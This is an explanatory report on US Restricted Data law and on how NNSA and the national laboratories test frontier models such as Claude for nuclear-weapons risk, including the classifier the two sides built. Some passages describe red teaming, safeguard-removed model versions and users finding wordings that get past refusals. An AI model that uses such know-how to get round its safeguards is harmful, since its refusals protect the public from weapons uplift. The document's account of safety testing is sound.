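# Restricted Data and nuclear-risk tests of AI models run with US national laboratories

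## Why nuclear tests of AI models involve secret information

A nuclear-risk test checks whether an AI model can help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) run some of these tests themselves on unclassified material, while other tests take place inside the US government. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for US nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models. Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

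Government nuclear tests of AI models raise a legal problem that most AI testing does not. Much of what a weapons expert knows is Restricted Data, which is information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials that the Atomic Energy Act keeps secret unless officials have declassified it or removed it from the category. Nobody may share it with a person who isn't authorized to receive it, even if that person works at the company whose model is being tested.

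### What a developer wants to learn

Developers want to measure how much further a person gets with a model than with public sources alone. A model that can explain nuclear fission is no cause for alarm, since the explanation is in any physics textbook. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described tests of this kind for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, with traditional search tools as the point of comparison. It concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough for proliferation by itself, but could change the information available to a proliferator and in some cases cut several hours from the research.

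Building a nuclear weapon takes more than information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which uses a mathematical model to study how AI might change the risk of proliferation, assumes that AI quickly shortens design work while physics and the supply of material impose hard limits. Nobody has measured whether this is true, but it is a fair reason not to treat a model's high test score as a prediction that someone will build a bomb.

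One common method is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model give harmful help. Model output is the text, code or other material the model produces in reply. An evaluation result is any record or judgment of how the model did, from one graded answer to an overall conclusion. Developers publish some of these results in a system card, a document released with the model.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, but it is still a good example of how much a company can test by itself. OpenAI had nine experts on radiological and nuclear subjects hold 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The experts rated 32 conversations Low risk and 10 Medium, after further reviewers lowered four initial High ratings. OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear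 engineer at MIT. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, and the other had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people seldom write down). The released version of o1 scored 70% on the harder set. OpenAI gave the model its lowest rating, Low, for radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI said it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its tests, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the US Department of Energy.

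### Why a company cannot settle the question alone

Grading a model's answers to hard questions about nuclear weapons can require classified information. Suppose a model replies with two pages of specific, confident engineering. An outside expert can check the reply against the open literature, but only people who have worked with the classified data can judge whether it is right on points that the open literature omits or gets wrong. Without them, a developer may mistake fluent nonsense for a dangerous answer or fail to recognize a correct detail.

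Hiring a former weapons designer does not get around this. The designer may know the right answer, but telling uncleared colleagues that the model has found it would reveal the secret. The Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification* (2012), a booklet for newly cleared employees, similarly tells them not to comment on the accuracy of classified information they find in a newspaper or on the internet, because the fact that it appeared there is itself classified. Anthropic, explaining why it went to NNSA, wrote that the sensitivity of the information makes these evaluations challenging "for a private company acting alone".

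Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a model that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to protect, according to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. This is a good argument against the idea that a chatbot could recite a stolen document. It is weaker if a model can work something out from public physics, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* cites recent research in which large models produced new proofs and reaction mechanisms. Finding out whether a particular model's answers about weapons only repeat its training data or go beyond it requires testing by someone who knows the secrets.

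### NNSA, the laboratories and access to secrets

Those people work mostly for DOE or its contractors. Salem's *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (2025) describes NNSA as DOE's semi-autonomous agency in charge of maintaining the nuclear stockpile. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, DOE, through NNSA, leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. Much of the technical expertise is in the national laboratories, which are DOE research laboratories usually run by contractors. According to Bracken's *Nuclear weapons risk analysis, procurement and more*, there are 17 of them. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are at the center of weapons work.

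The laboratories also use AI models for their own research, separately from testing them. NNSA (2025) announced that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, some OpenAI researchers hold security clearances, and the company planned for them to review how the laboratories use its models. A developer may therefore have both cleared and uncleared people on the same team.

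Officials expected the tests themselves to require secret information. In the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* of October 2024, the Biden administration directed DOE to seek the capability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risk, with classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data". This does not show that every later test used Restricted Data, and a later administration may have replaced the directive.

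A cleared person holds a government security clearance, which sets the highest level of classified information that person may see. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in rising order of the harm that disclosure could do. The National Academies' *A Description of the Current System*, a chapter from a 1995 review of DOE's secrecy rules, explains that a cleared person must also have a need to know the information. An engineer who kept a Top Secret clearance from an earlier defense job has no right to read a laboratory's answer key out of curiosity. An authorized recipient is someone who may lawfully be given a particular piece of classified information, so the same person may be authorized to receive a test's questions but not its answers.

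The need-to-know rule goes back to the Second World War. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build the atomic bomb, let people see only the classified information their jobs required. Quist found that civilian scientific administrators had adopted this practice earlier, partly to persuade the military that scientists could keep secrets, although General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, has a reputation for inventing it.

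### Two systems of secrecy

US law protects secrets through two systems, and an AI test can involve both.

Most government secrets are national security information. The president sets the rules for it by executive order, and this kind of information, however sensitive, is classified only once an authorized official decides it needs protection. Secrets about cyber weaknesses usually fall into this category. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for classified benchmarking of what AI models can do in cyber operations, so secret testing of AI is no longer limited to nuclear risks.

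Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody creates it, without any official having to classify it, so specialists call it "born classified". Congress defined it by subject in the Atomic Energy Act, broadly as information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material. The information doesn't have to belong to the government. Quist points out that a private person could originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it, because they lack a clearance or a need to know.

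Sources differ on how automatic this classification is in practice. Quist treats it as the direct effect of the statute, while the National Academies chapter presents "born classified" as DOE's interpretation of the statute. Under the current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of DOE's Office of Classification has made an initial determination. For information that private persons generate outside any government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing. That provision matters a good deal when the new information comes from a company's model.

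Officials can set a date or event after which national security information is declassified automatically. Restricted Data, however, stays secret until an authorized reviewer declassifies it, even in documents from the 1950s.

Staff usually work from a classification guide rather than the statute. A guide is an official document that lists which kinds of information are classified and at what level. In 1995 DOE had about 880 detailed guides, and about 5,000 people in the department and its contractors had formal authority to apply them to documents. Some volumes of the guidance are classified, so an uncleared employee of a developer may be unable to read the rule that determines whether a document is secret.

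Not all nuclear information is secret. Over the decades officials have declassified whole areas, largely to help commercial users, and by 1995 civil power reactors and nuclear fuel reprocessing were open subjects. Weapon design, the production of weapons material, military reactors and isotope separation were among the subjects that still contained Restricted Data. A model can therefore do very well on a nuclear engineering exam without drawing on any Restricted Data.

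### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

The secrecy began with scientists rather than the government. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a physicist then at Columbia University, started urging colleagues to hold back papers on uranium fission. By June 1940 a committee proposed by the physicist Gregory Breit was screening such papers before publication. Quist thinks the restraint may have mattered a great deal. One withheld paper reported a measurement on a reactor material. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and ignored the material for the rest of the war.

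After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have restricted related technical information but left basic scientific information free. Legislators found the two hard to separate. News of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada broke early in 1946, and members doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave enough protection. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on August 1, 1946, dropped the distinction. It put nearly all atomic energy information in a new category called Restricted Data, required a clearance for access, and transferred the field from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

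Congress replaced the 1946 Act in 1954, largely because it wanted industry to build power reactors. In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower had also proposed spreading the civil uses of nuclear energy abroad. The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, though it now explicitly mentioned the design of weapons. The rules for releasing information changed more. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release information only if publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. From 1954 the test was whether publication carried "undue risk", which left more room for judgment, and the Commission had to keep Restricted Data under continuous review.

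The 1954 Act also let the Commission and the Defense Department jointly move information mainly about the military use of weapons into a separate category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified. The Commission no longer exists, and DOE has held its powers over Restricted Data since 1977.

Neither Congress anticipated machines that write, but a developer's employee who works on a nuclear-risk test must work within the system they built. The employee needs to know which parts of the test, including prompts, model outputs and evaluation results, are Restricted Data. An employee who believes that the test was unsound, or that the company has described its result wrongly, also needs to know how to report this lawfully. The law bars employers from retaliating against employees for certain reports, known as protected disclosures. But an email with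 the wrong detail in it, even a well-intentioned one, can cause a spill, in which classified information reaches a system or person not approved for it.

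## How the tests with NNSA and the national laboratories are run

Anthropic has published the fullest account of how NNSA tests a company's model, so much of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from one developer. It released that account in pieces that are not entirely consistent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates the company's formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024, but its August 2025 announcement, *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, gives April 2024. Both dates can be right if the parties made their agreement in February and began testing in April, when, according to Axios, NNSA started red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet.

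NNSA then began testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a pilot program that was to run through February 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with NNSA on these evaluations, though it did not name the models.

### Moving the model to the government

When a member of the public uses Claude, each question goes to computers outside the government, and the company may keep a record of it. This would be unsuitable for a nuclear weapons expert, because a well-chosen question can reveal almost as much as an answer. If a tester asks repeatedly about one step in a process and ignores ten others, the pattern suggests which step matters.

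The tests therefore took place in a setting the government controlled or approved. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use, according to Axios. NNSA staff then spent a year red teaming Claude models in what Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* calls a secure environment. This is presumably the top secret environment Anthropic described to Axios in 2024. Neither account specifies whether NNSA, another agency or AWS ran the system.

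This arrangement protects the questions, but because the developer cannot read the exchanges, it cannot notice when a tester phrases a question badly or when the model would have done better with a calculator or a search tool. Getting a model to perform as well as it can, known as elicitation, is a separate skill. In its automated weapons-related tests of Opus 4.6, which were mostly about biology, Anthropic said it gave the model tools, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. Weapons experts may be less skilled at elicitation than Anthropic's staff. If they are poor at it, NNSA's tests will understate what a determined user could get from Claude.

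Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and NNSA was still testing it in November, when the public had been using it for months. Tests that finish after a model is public can help the company improve its safeguards, but they can't stop a dangerous model from being released.

### What the testers are trying to find out

A nuclear-risk test can measure the information a model has learned or the information it will give a user. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may withhold dangerous information it has learned. Users sometimes find wordings that get around the refusals, and the only protection then is whatever the model hasn't learned.

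To separate what the model knows from what it refuses to share, Anthropic ran some of its biological tests on "helpful-only" versions of Opus 4.6, with the safeguards removed. In its short passage on nuclear risk, Anthropic does not mention which version NNSA received. Axios described the 2024 work as a check that Claude wasn't sharing dangerous information and that people could not abuse it to develop weapons, which suggests that NNSA was at least partly testing the safeguards. If NNSA saw only the public version, a reassuring result might mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that its refusals held up during the test. A company needs to know which, because it can fix weak refusals fairly quickly but cannot easily remove knowledge from a finished model.

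### What comes back to the company

NNSA tells Anthropic very little of what it learns from the tests. To protect sensitive nuclear information, Anthropic wrote, NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance". As an invented example (Anthropic does not publish the results), suppose testers ask a model 200 questions and find 15 of the answers accurate enough to worry them. The company might receive the number 15, or a single rating, along with advice to strengthen refusals in some broad area. The questions, the answers and the reasons for each judgment would stay with NNSA.

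For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's teams for biology, cyber risks and a newer field called Takeoff Intel wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities. A separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticized it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risk, then decided which safeguards the model needed. One of the thresholds they applied covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

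For the biological part of that threshold, the reviewers had a lot of evidence to examine, including a trial in which people with access to the model performed about twice as well as people without it. For the nuclear part, Anthropic ran no evaluations of its own and relied on NNSA. Nobody at Anthropic can check how a nuclear answer was graded if NNSA has not shared it, whereas an internal reviewer can ask a colleague how she graded a virology task.

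OpenAI could question every grade in its unclassified tests of o1, but those tests covered only the steps that its experts could judge without secret data. Anthropic has a judgment from people who know the secret data, but little means of checking it. On this evidence, neither company had a complete nuclear assessment that its own staff could inspect in full.

In November 2024, Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings from the public but told Axios that it intended to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. In August 2025, it said it would instead share its approach to building a safeguard with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier models.

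That safeguard is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. To build it, NNSA and Anthropic had to share more with each other than they did for the tests. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to receive it. Anthropic did not say that the list was unclassified, but it used the list to build a filter for ordinary commercial traffic and expected other developers to do something similar, so the list probably contained no Restricted Data.

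Anthropic also had to keep its users' conversations private, so it and NNSA tested the classifier on invented prompts. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. They repeated this until the classifier improved, and by Anthropic's count it labeled about 96% of the invented prompts correctly.

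| Material | Who starts with it | What the other side receives |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Anthropic | NNSA staff can question it in a secure environment |
| Red-teaming prompts, model outputs and grades | NNSA | Anthropic gets high-level metrics and guidance |
| Warning signs of weapons-related conversations | NNSA | Anthropic gets a list written so that its team may have it |
| Example prompts | NNSA | Anthropic uses them to generate more |
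| Classifier labels on invented prompts | Anthropic | NNSA checks them and comments |
| Real users' conversations | Anthropic | Nothing, under the method Anthropic described |

Outsiders can therefore learn little from the classifier about how any Claude model did in NNSA's tests. NNSA might have wanted such a filter because the models' results were alarming, or because it expected that later models' results would be.

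### Testing a model and using it

Most agreements between AI companies and national laboratories are agreements to use the model, though news reports often treat any such agreement as a safety test. For example, under OpenAI's agreement of January 2025, Los Alamos runs the company's models on Venado to help scientists with their work. The scientists may notice that a model is surprisingly good at a weapons problem, but their job is not to find out what it would tell a stranger, and nobody has to turn their impressions into an evaluation result. OpenAI's plan for its cleared researchers to review how the laboratories use the models is also a safety measure, but it concerns the behavior of scientists who already have access to the secrets.

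The same caution applies to military contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each for military uses of their models, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). These deals are evidence that the military wanted the models, but not that NNSA tested Google's or xAI's models for nuclear risk. DOE says its testing covers frontier models in general, so other companies may well have taken part, but the procedure described above is Anthropic's, and NNSA may have agreed on different terms with them.

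Government use and testing of Claude also overlapped. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership's purpose as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, whereas Anthropic's announcement describes it as assessing proliferation risk. In December 2025 Anthropic also began a partnership with DOE to introduce Claude to scientists at the national laboratories, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. From then on DOE both tested Claude and used it. This gives the department a practical reason to test carefully, but it also means that a dispute over how the government may use Claude can threaten the tests.

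### What the government has told its agencies to do

NNSA started testing Claude before any president had publicly directed it to test frontier models with Restricted Data. It first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet about six months before the Biden administration issued a memorandum with that directive in October 2024. When Anthropic made the tests public that November, Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of administration. The partnership with Anthropic continued under President Trump, and NNSA and Anthropic announced their classifier seven months into his second term.

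The memorandum's status is uncertain. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for it. Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, and then told officials to review what agencies had done under it. Revoking an executive order does not automatically cancel a memorandum that came out of it, so the direction to DOE may still stand, perhaps in altered form. NNSA does not appear to have needed that direction to continue the tests.

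The Commerce Department started a parallel effort through its AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the institute test their models for national security risks before release. In November 2024, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which brought together DOE, ten of its national laboratories, and defense, homeland security and health agencies. The taskforce's subjects included nuclear and radiological security.

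The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Anthropic (2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The institute tested Opus 4.6 for biological and cyber risks. Anthropic names only NNSA in the nuclear passage of the same system card, so the work seems to have been split by subject, with NNSA handling the nuclear part because it holds the secrets.

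The White House's June 2026 executive order on AI innovation and security provides for the government to test models before release if developers volunteer them. The framework that is to set the terms for this testing does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a nuclear test or what a developer would learn from one. Developers can still ask NNSA for a nuclear test but, as far as the public documents show, are not required to.

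### The first cloud for Restricted Data

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with AWS, for Secret/Restricted Data, which is information classified at the Secret level and in the Restricted Data category. NNSA described it as the first cloud environment to receive "enterprise authorization" for such information, which seems to mean permission covering the whole agency. The system is meant to connect NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites and give them shared tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis, while keeping boundaries between users. It will also run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program that Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI to speed up scientific discovery.

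NNSA did not mention tests of commercial models among the uses. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, told an AWS conference that the agency wants the cloud because industry now spends far more on AI than the government does, and agencies that cut themselves off will end up with outdated tools. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes him ruling out "a five- to seven-year procurement cycle". Testing is under the same time pressure, because if NNSA takes a year to get a new model into an approved system, the company will probably have replaced the model by then.

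NNSA had been testing Claude in a secure environment since 2024, with AWS helping Anthropic prepare. If no cloud had agency-wide permission to handle Secret/Restricted Data until June 2026, it is unclear whether the testers could have entered Restricted Data into Claude, or where they could lawfully have stored an answer that contained it.

Anthropic describes the environment as top secret, but a system approved for top secret intelligence reports is not automatically approved for nuclear weapons data.

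Perhaps the testers kept Restricted Data off the system. A weapons expert could ask a question based on public information, compare the reply with what she knows, and record her judgment on a separate system that NNSA has approved. This would work well for most replies but badly for the few that matter most, because a correct answer to a hard question might contain Restricted Data even if the question did not.

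NNSA may also have used a smaller, separately approved system. OpenAI's models reached Venado in 2025, well before the new cloud existed. The October 2024 memorandum shows that officials wanted tests using Restricted Data, and NNSA had ways to run them without an agency-wide cloud.

The June 2026 announcement is therefore compatible with either account and does not prove that the earlier tests were free of Restricted Data. It may matter more for future tests. If NNSA puts commercial models on the new cloud, experts at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore could grade the same answers without moving them between separate systems, and NNSA could compare different companies' models under the same conditions.

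### The break with Anthropic in 2026

On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology over a dispute unrelated to the nuclear tests. According to Salem, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded unrestricted use of Claude, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that act without human involvement. Salem, citing the *Washington Post*, writes that the dispute reached a crisis point over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

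Trump gave agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said in PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that Claude was by then widely used across the government, including in classified settings.

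Trump's order applied to NNSA, and any laboratory contractor that also works for the military had to consider Hegseth's announcement too. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", but the statement did not mention the nuclear tests. There is a good argument that the tests fall outside the order's purpose, because an agency that attacks a model to find its dangers is not relying on it. But Trump had told agencies to stop working with the company's technology, and a cautious lawyer could easily read that as covering the tests.

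Anthropic's later publications do not reveal what happened. Its system card for Opus 4.6, with the passage on NNSA, came out earlier in February, and its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same month, still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, covers chemical and biological weapons and lists no nuclear evaluation in its contents. The company's summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in September and October, also cover chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, lists three threat models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: misaligned AI systems, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

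A change in company policy explains this silence better than Trump's order does. The Opus 4.6 card applied thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, while the thresholds in the Opus 5 card, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons. Between the two cards, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3, which it dates to February 24, three days before the order. Without a nuclear threshold, Anthropic has less reason to describe nuclear tests, even if they continue. Because it never published NNSA's results, it could also drop the passage without withholding any figure it used to report.

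The six-month phase-out would have ended in late August 2026. By October, relations between Anthropic and the civilian agencies had improved at least somewhat. CoinGape reports that Anthropic committed $150 million over three years at a White House summit on October 8 to give researchers at more than 15 federal agencies access to Claude, and that it plans to work with federal laboratories on fusion energy and quantum computing. CoinGape is mainly a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source for federal policy. Its report covers scientists' use of Claude and does not mention nuclear testing, so it does not show whether NNSA stopped its tests, continued them through the dispute or has since resumed them.

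CoinGape adds that federal contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company could afford to lose them. NNSA's tests would be harder to replace, because Anthropic had no nuclear evaluations of its own when it published the Opus 4.6 card.

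## What the law counts as Restricted Data

Section 11(y) of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2014(y)) defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. Without that exception, a literal reading would make most university courses in nuclear engineering secret. DOE's decisions and regulations have greatly narrowed the category.

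### Three subjects and one exclusion

The first subject is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". Utilization covers more than how a bomb works. Title 10, Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists kinds of information that officials should presume to be Restricted Data, including where the military deploys existing weapons, how large their explosions are, and how someone might sabotage them. The list also includes detailed weapon designs, even for weapons no longer in the stockpile.

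The second subject is the "production of special nuclear material". The Act uses "special nuclear material" to mean plutonium and uranium enriched in particular isotopes, the materials that can sustain the chain reaction in a weapon. A company that enriches uranium for power stations may therefore hold Restricted Data without ever having worked on a weapon.

The third subject is the "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy", which, read literally, includes every nuclear power station. Most of what is still secret in this area concerns military reactors, especially those that power submarines and other warships.

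Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* notes that the 1946 definition of Restricted Data used "fissionable material" and "power" where the present one uses special nuclear material and energy. Quist also points out that the Act does not use the word "classified" for Restricted Data. It only provides for declassifying it, so readers have to infer that it was classified.

The "data" in Restricted Data includes facts and knowledge as well as numbers. *Restricted Data*, an entry in the Department of Energy's list of official definitions, uses "information" and "data" interchangeably, and Part 1045 defines information as facts, data or knowledge in any medium. A spoken remark, a whiteboard sketch or a paraphrase that shares no words with the original document can therefore contain Restricted Data. Part 1045 uses "matter" for the physical or electronic thing that holds the information,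 such as an email.

The exclusion at the end of the definition depends on section 142 of the Act, which lets the government either declassify information or move it into one of two neighboring categories that are still secret. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires the Commission, whose role DOE now fills, to identify from time to time the data that it can publish without undue risk to the common defense and security, and then to have that data declassified. Declassified information drops out of the definition automatically, so Congress does not need to amend it.

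### The rules in force

DOE's authority over Restricted Data extends across the whole government, and Part 1045 sets out how DOE and other agencies must use that authority. DOE rewrote the part in December 2018 and amended it in 2023. Its sections now run from 1045.5 to 1045.225, so a citation in an older manual may lead to the wrong rule or to a section that no longer exists.

In 2026 the Department of Energy nearly set Part 1045 to expire on July 13, 2031, through a new section 1045.226. An executive order of April 2025 had required the department to put expiry dates on regulations issued under the Atomic Energy Act and four other energy statutes. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have done so for 28 parts of its regulations. Most would have expired after a year unless the Secretary of Energy extended them. Part 1045 was among seven that would have lasted five years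 because they deal with classified information, security and safety.

Foley's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that DOE withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect, after receiving objections. One commenter complained that regulations could expire even if DOE never held the public consultations it had promised. But DOE had published an identical proposal on the same day as the rule, and the proposal was still pending when Foley wrote.

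If Part 1045 ever lapsed, nuclear secrets would not become public, because the statute itself defines Restricted Data. The lapse would remove the published criteria, the ban on classifying information for improper reasons, and the deadlines for decisions. Staff would still have to protect Restricted Data but would have fewer ways to find out what it is or to argue that an official had made a mistake.

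### Who decides about new information

When a weapons laboratory discovers something that no existing rule covers, only the director of DOE's Office of Classification can make the initial determination that it is Restricted Data. The laboratory, the Defense Department and intelligence agencies do not have that authority.

The director first checks that nobody is trying to classify the information for a forbidden reason, then looks at whether it falls in an area that the regulation presumes to be secret or open. After that the director weighs seven criteria:

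- whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to an expert, that classifying it would make the system look foolish
- whether publishing it would help someone build countermeasures or otherwise endanger a US weapon
- whether it would significantly help a potential adversary develop nuclear weapons or produce the material for them
- whether it would help terrorists do so, or help them use nuclear material in an attack
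- whether publication would damage US foreign relations
- whether publication would benefit the public, including through debate, education and economic growth
- whether publication would help a government program by cutting its costs or making it more acceptable to the public

The regulation does not assign weights to these considerations, two of which favor publication. It bars the director from classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

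The test in Part 1045 is narrower than the one in the statute. Section 11(y) defines Restricted Data only by subject, but Part 1045 also requires that the unauthorized release of new information could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. Quist reads the Act as applying automatically, so that the government can remove information from the category but not add it. The two positions can be reconciled, because finding that new information poses no undue risk has the same effect as declassifying it immediately.

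### Guides and the people who apply them

The director rarely sees an ordinary laboratory document. Decisions go into classification guides, which employees called RD Derivative Classifiers apply to particular reports, slides and emails. They decide whether a document contains information DOE has already classified, but they cannot classify new information.

Derivative classifiers train before they start and again every two years. They may classify documents only in subjects where they have expertise, so a specialist in reactor fuel should not classify documents about warhead electronics. Each classifier must have a written appointment, except for the Defense Department's own personnel. Contractors' employees can be appointed, and the national laboratories could not function otherwise. In principle, a cleared employee of an AI developer working under a government contract could be appointed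 too, although few such employees would have the necessary weapons expertise.

If no guide covers a document, the classifier must refer the question to the agency's Restricted Data management official, who sends it to the director if they know of no guidance either. The director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance already classifies the information. If it does not, the director must make an initial determination and report it within 90 days of receiving the document. In the meantime, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret Restricted Data. An AI team could easily release its model before it receives a ruling on an unusual test record.

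Derivative classifiers can raise a document's classification, but they need separate authority to declassify it and cannot clear it for public release. Anyone who intends to publish a document that may contain Restricted Data must have DOE review it first.

### Levels and categories

"Secret" and "Restricted Data" are answers to different questions. The category identifies the legal system that protects the information, while the level measures potential harm. Restricted Data can be at any of the three levels:

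- Top Secret, if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage to national security
- Secret, if it could cause serious damage
- Confidential, if it could cause undue risk to the common defense and security

The definition of Confidential repeats the test that new information must meet to be Restricted Data at all. DOE should therefore not classify information that would do less harm than that test requires.

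People who have worked only with military or intelligence secrets can easily overlook the category. Part 1045 requires the classification level at the top and bottom of a document's front page but makes the category optional there, so the banner may read simply "SECRET". The front page must also carry a notice that the document contains Restricted Data, and readers can tell from this notice that the Atomic Energy Act applies.

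### Reasons for which officials may not classify

Part 1045 forbids officials to classify information as Restricted Data, or to keep it classified, in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency
- restrain competition
- prevent or delay the release of information that needs no protection for national security or nonproliferation
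- restrict circulation unduly by assigning the wrong level
- prevent or delay the release of information that bears solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety

The ban also covers Formerly Restricted Data and transclassified foreign nuclear information, the two secret categories into which DOE can move Restricted Data. Anyone who misclassifies information, even through negligence, may face sanctions.

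This list limits the reasons for secrecy but does not release information that is properly secret. Suppose a laboratory grades an AI model's answers wrongly, and an internal memo about the mistake quotes a real detail of a weapon's design. Officials may not classify the memo to hide the mistake, but the design detail is Restricted Data in any document, so the memo is classified for as long as it contains that detail. Part 1045 recommends putting the secret material in a classified addendum when that would let the public see more of the rest.

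Proving a bad motive is also difficult. Few officials write down that they are classifying something to avoid embarrassment, and an official with that motive may also sincerely believe the document is sensitive. An employee who thinks a document is wrongly classified will usually do better to argue that the information fails the seven criteria, or that no guide covers it, than to accuse the classifier of a cover-up.

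### Why "all data" is much less than all data

For many years the Department of Energy (DOE) published a running list of the information that it and its predecessors had declassified. The 2001 edition, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present*, gives the decisions in their original wording as far as possible, to show the amount and kinds of information declassified. The next edition, a 169-page document dated January 2002, was the eighth and last. DOE marked it "Official Use Only" and did not publish it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009), DOE released it only after the federation requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

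DOE continued to declassify information after the list stopped. An index kept by the Federation of American Scientists includes annual reports on Restricted Data up to 2010 and separate decisions, including one about deployed strategic warheads and one about a single technique in a laser process for plutonium. Decisions can be that specific, so DOE may release one technique and keep the rest of a process secret.

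The list is therefore useful as a history of declassification but a poor guide to what can be released. DOE warned in the 2001 edition that anyone declassifying a document must use the classification guides written for that purpose. A developer's employee who finds a topic on the list can conclude that DOE has released something about it, but not that a particular paragraph about it is safe to publish.

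The presumptions in Part 1045 are a better guide to where the line runs now. They often divide a single subject according to the amount of detail or the conditions involved:

| Subject | Presumed open | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Most physical and chemical properties at ordinary temperature and pressure | Properties in the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if useful mainly for weapons work |
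| Making nuclear material | General descriptions and theory of operation | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not share or need |
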